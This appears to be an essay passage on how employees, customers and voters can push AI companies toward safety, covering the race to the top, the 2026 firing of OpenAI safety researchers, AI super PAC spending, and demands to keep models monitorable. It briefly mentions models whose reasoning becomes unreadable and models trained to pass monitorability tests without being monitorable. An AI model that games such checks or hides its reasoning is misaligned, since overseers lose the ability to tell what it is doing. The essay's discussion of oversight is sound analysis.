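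In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The employees had changed the company's policy, but its leaders could still reverse it, and they dropped the promise in 2025.

Resigning alone also removes a worried person from the company's decisions. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, saying that safety had become less important there than new products. He joined Anthropic, and he signed the July statement. His move helped a rival that he trusted more, but OpenAI lost one of its leading advocates for safety.

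### The race to the top

Amodei thinks people's job choices can improve the whole industry. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top, and stresses that he does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds dangerous AI.

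Recruitment can spread cheap safety practices much more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a rival loses ten good researchers because it lacks some safety practice, and each would have been worth $5 million to it. It will then adopt the practice if doing so costs less than $50 million. Giving up the risky training method in the earlier example would cost $2 billion, so the rival would have to be losing 400 such researchers.

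The known cases fit this pattern. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. In September 2026 Altman endorsed embedded evaluators on the same day that Amodei proposed them. He responded too quickly for recruits or customers to have had much influence, though public attention may have played a part. OpenAI went first with data on perplexity, and Anthropic followed.

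Companies can copy each other's weaknesses too. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The good practices that spread were all documents, disclosures or access for outsiders. No company in these cases gave up a profitable way of training its models.

Staying near the front of AI development gives a company more influence, but Mowshowitz objects that it also speeds up everyone else. Amodei accepts that the tension is real. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, and he believes its record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs.

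Suppose Anthropic lowers the risk of disaster by two percentage points through its example, but raises it by half a point for each month by which it speeds up the field. It then reduces the risk overall only if it speeds up the field by less than four months. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect. Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for staying in the lead, because a company slightly behind could have some of the same influence while doing less to speed up its rivals.

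### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models possible to monitor. He and Korbak had led the 2025 paper that warned that models' reasoning might stop being readable.

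OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

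The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Wang says the company objected to her having accessed an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. All three deny leaking the news about Astra's design, and say the leak damaged their work on limits that companies could share.

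Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without OpenAI's records. Wang acknowledges that she saw something she should not have seen, but by her explanation it was a minor accident. A company also has good reasons to protect secrets, especially during a security investigation.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking out, whichever side is right, because staff do not know which actions led to the dismissals. In the example of the ten researchers, suppose the news makes each of them want one more colleague to speak first. The researcher who would have spoken alone now waits for somebody else, so nobody speaks. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help even if the dismissals were justified, because employees would know what they could safely do.

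### Customers who can switch

Amodei mentions customers only in passing. There is little public evidence that customers have switched AI companies over the safety of a training method, but they have changed production methods in other industries. In 2015, after years of campaigning by animal welfare groups, McDonald's promised to use only cage-free eggs in its American restaurants within ten years. It met that goal in 2024. By then about 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages, up from less than 10% in 2015, though several states had also passed laws against cages.

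The egg campaign had advantages. "Cage-free" is easy to understand, inspectors can see whether a barn has cages, and a few large buyers account for many eggs. AI companies have large business customers too, but those customers cannot tell from a model's answers how the developer trained it, so they would have to trust an auditor.

Enough customers would also have to care. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion and keeps half of each extra dollar as profit. If a risky method adds $2 billion in profit, customers who provide more than 8% of revenue would have to leave before the company would make more money without the method. Those customers would need a safer supplier, and the company would have to be unable to replace them. When OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve, other customers could have replaced anyone who left.

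Some customers press AI companies not to slow down. In September, subscribers sued four of these companies over a coordinated slowdown, which could leave subscribers with fewer or weaker products.

Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are reliable and have avoided crashes. But it is harder to notice that a model has become difficult to monitor than that a plane has crashed, and customers may even welcome the new model because it is faster and cheaper.

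### Voters and election spending

Surveys suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Pew Research Center found the same year that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face. They also measured stated opinions, which may have little effect on how people vote.

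AI investors and executives spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes strict state regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Its main opponent, Public First, supports regulation and has received $20 million from Anthropic.

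The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to figures from The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). About 42% of it went to supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost in June, and said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Other legislators may also have concluded from it that sponsoring an AI law could hurt them in later elections.

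*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs then changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. A committee can easily look successful by mostly backing safe candidates. If it backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and loses four of five close races, it can still claim 41 wins out of 45. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this criticism of the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, which spent $250 million between them. Most of the money they spent on races it could have affected went to losing candidates.

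The AI super PACs' biggest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Republicans did badly overall, and many candidates would have lost whatever the AI industry spent, so Public First overstated the results when it called them a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

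Most of the public anger had little to do with how companies train their models. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centres was the issue that helped Democrats win Congress. Voters who block a data centre may slow AI development by limiting computing power. But they may also encourage developers to get more out of the chips they have, for instance with recurrent depth, which would make models' reasoning harder to read.

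### Why the warnings meet distrust

Companies that warn about their own products face suspicion. Some sceptics think talk of extinction is meant to make AI seem all-powerful, and Coxon felt he had to deny that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Amodei writes that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. President Trump objected to the calls for a slowdown in September. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, asked whether the major developers had "finally come to their senses", but noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

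A company accused of marketing can respond by doing something expensive that outsiders can check. But it cannot satisfy every critic, because a longer delay would please Mowshowitz and displease Trump.

The 2022 essay offers campaigners a useful test, which is to drop any plan that would fail once everybody knew about it and the reasons behind it. An open call for a slowdown passes this test, but secretly encouraging accidents or job losses to turn the public against AI does not.

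### A particular method or a general slowdown?

Demanding a particular training method would address the danger directly. If Brandes is right, persuading companies to abandon open-ended reinforcement learning would do more good than persuading them to delay it by a year. But the technical case is hard to explain to the public, as Herd warned. Experts also disagree about which method is safer, so a successful campaign could make matters worse. Campaigners would find it hard to admit a mistake after years of telling supporters that one method was the safe one.

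A slowdown is much easier to explain. People who worry about jobs, cyberattacks or extinction can all support it, whatever they think about reinforcement learning. It also gives researchers time to find out which methods are safer. But a slowdown doesn't require companies to change their methods, and they could use the time to prepare a larger version of the same system.

Korbak and colleagues take a middle position, asking frontier companies to stop making changes that reduce monitorability for as long as safety depends on it. This rules out a result rather than a method, so nobody has to settle the argument between Brandes and his critics. It is also fairly easy to explain, since most people can understand why a company should be able to tell what its AI is doing. The main difficulty is measuring monitorability, because a company could choose a lenient test or train its models to do well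 on the test without making them easier to monitor in practice.

The best demand depends on who is making it. Voters can ask for a slowdown and for independent inspectors without knowing how training works. Large customers can ask for an auditor's report on how well a model can be monitored before they sign a contract. Only employees can see a risky design while there is still time to change it, so they are in the best position to object to a particular method. They could pledge to refuse work on designs that are harder to monitor once an agreed number of colleagues had signed. Nobody would have to risk refusing alone, but the pledge would work only if employees could discuss it without fear of losing their jobs.
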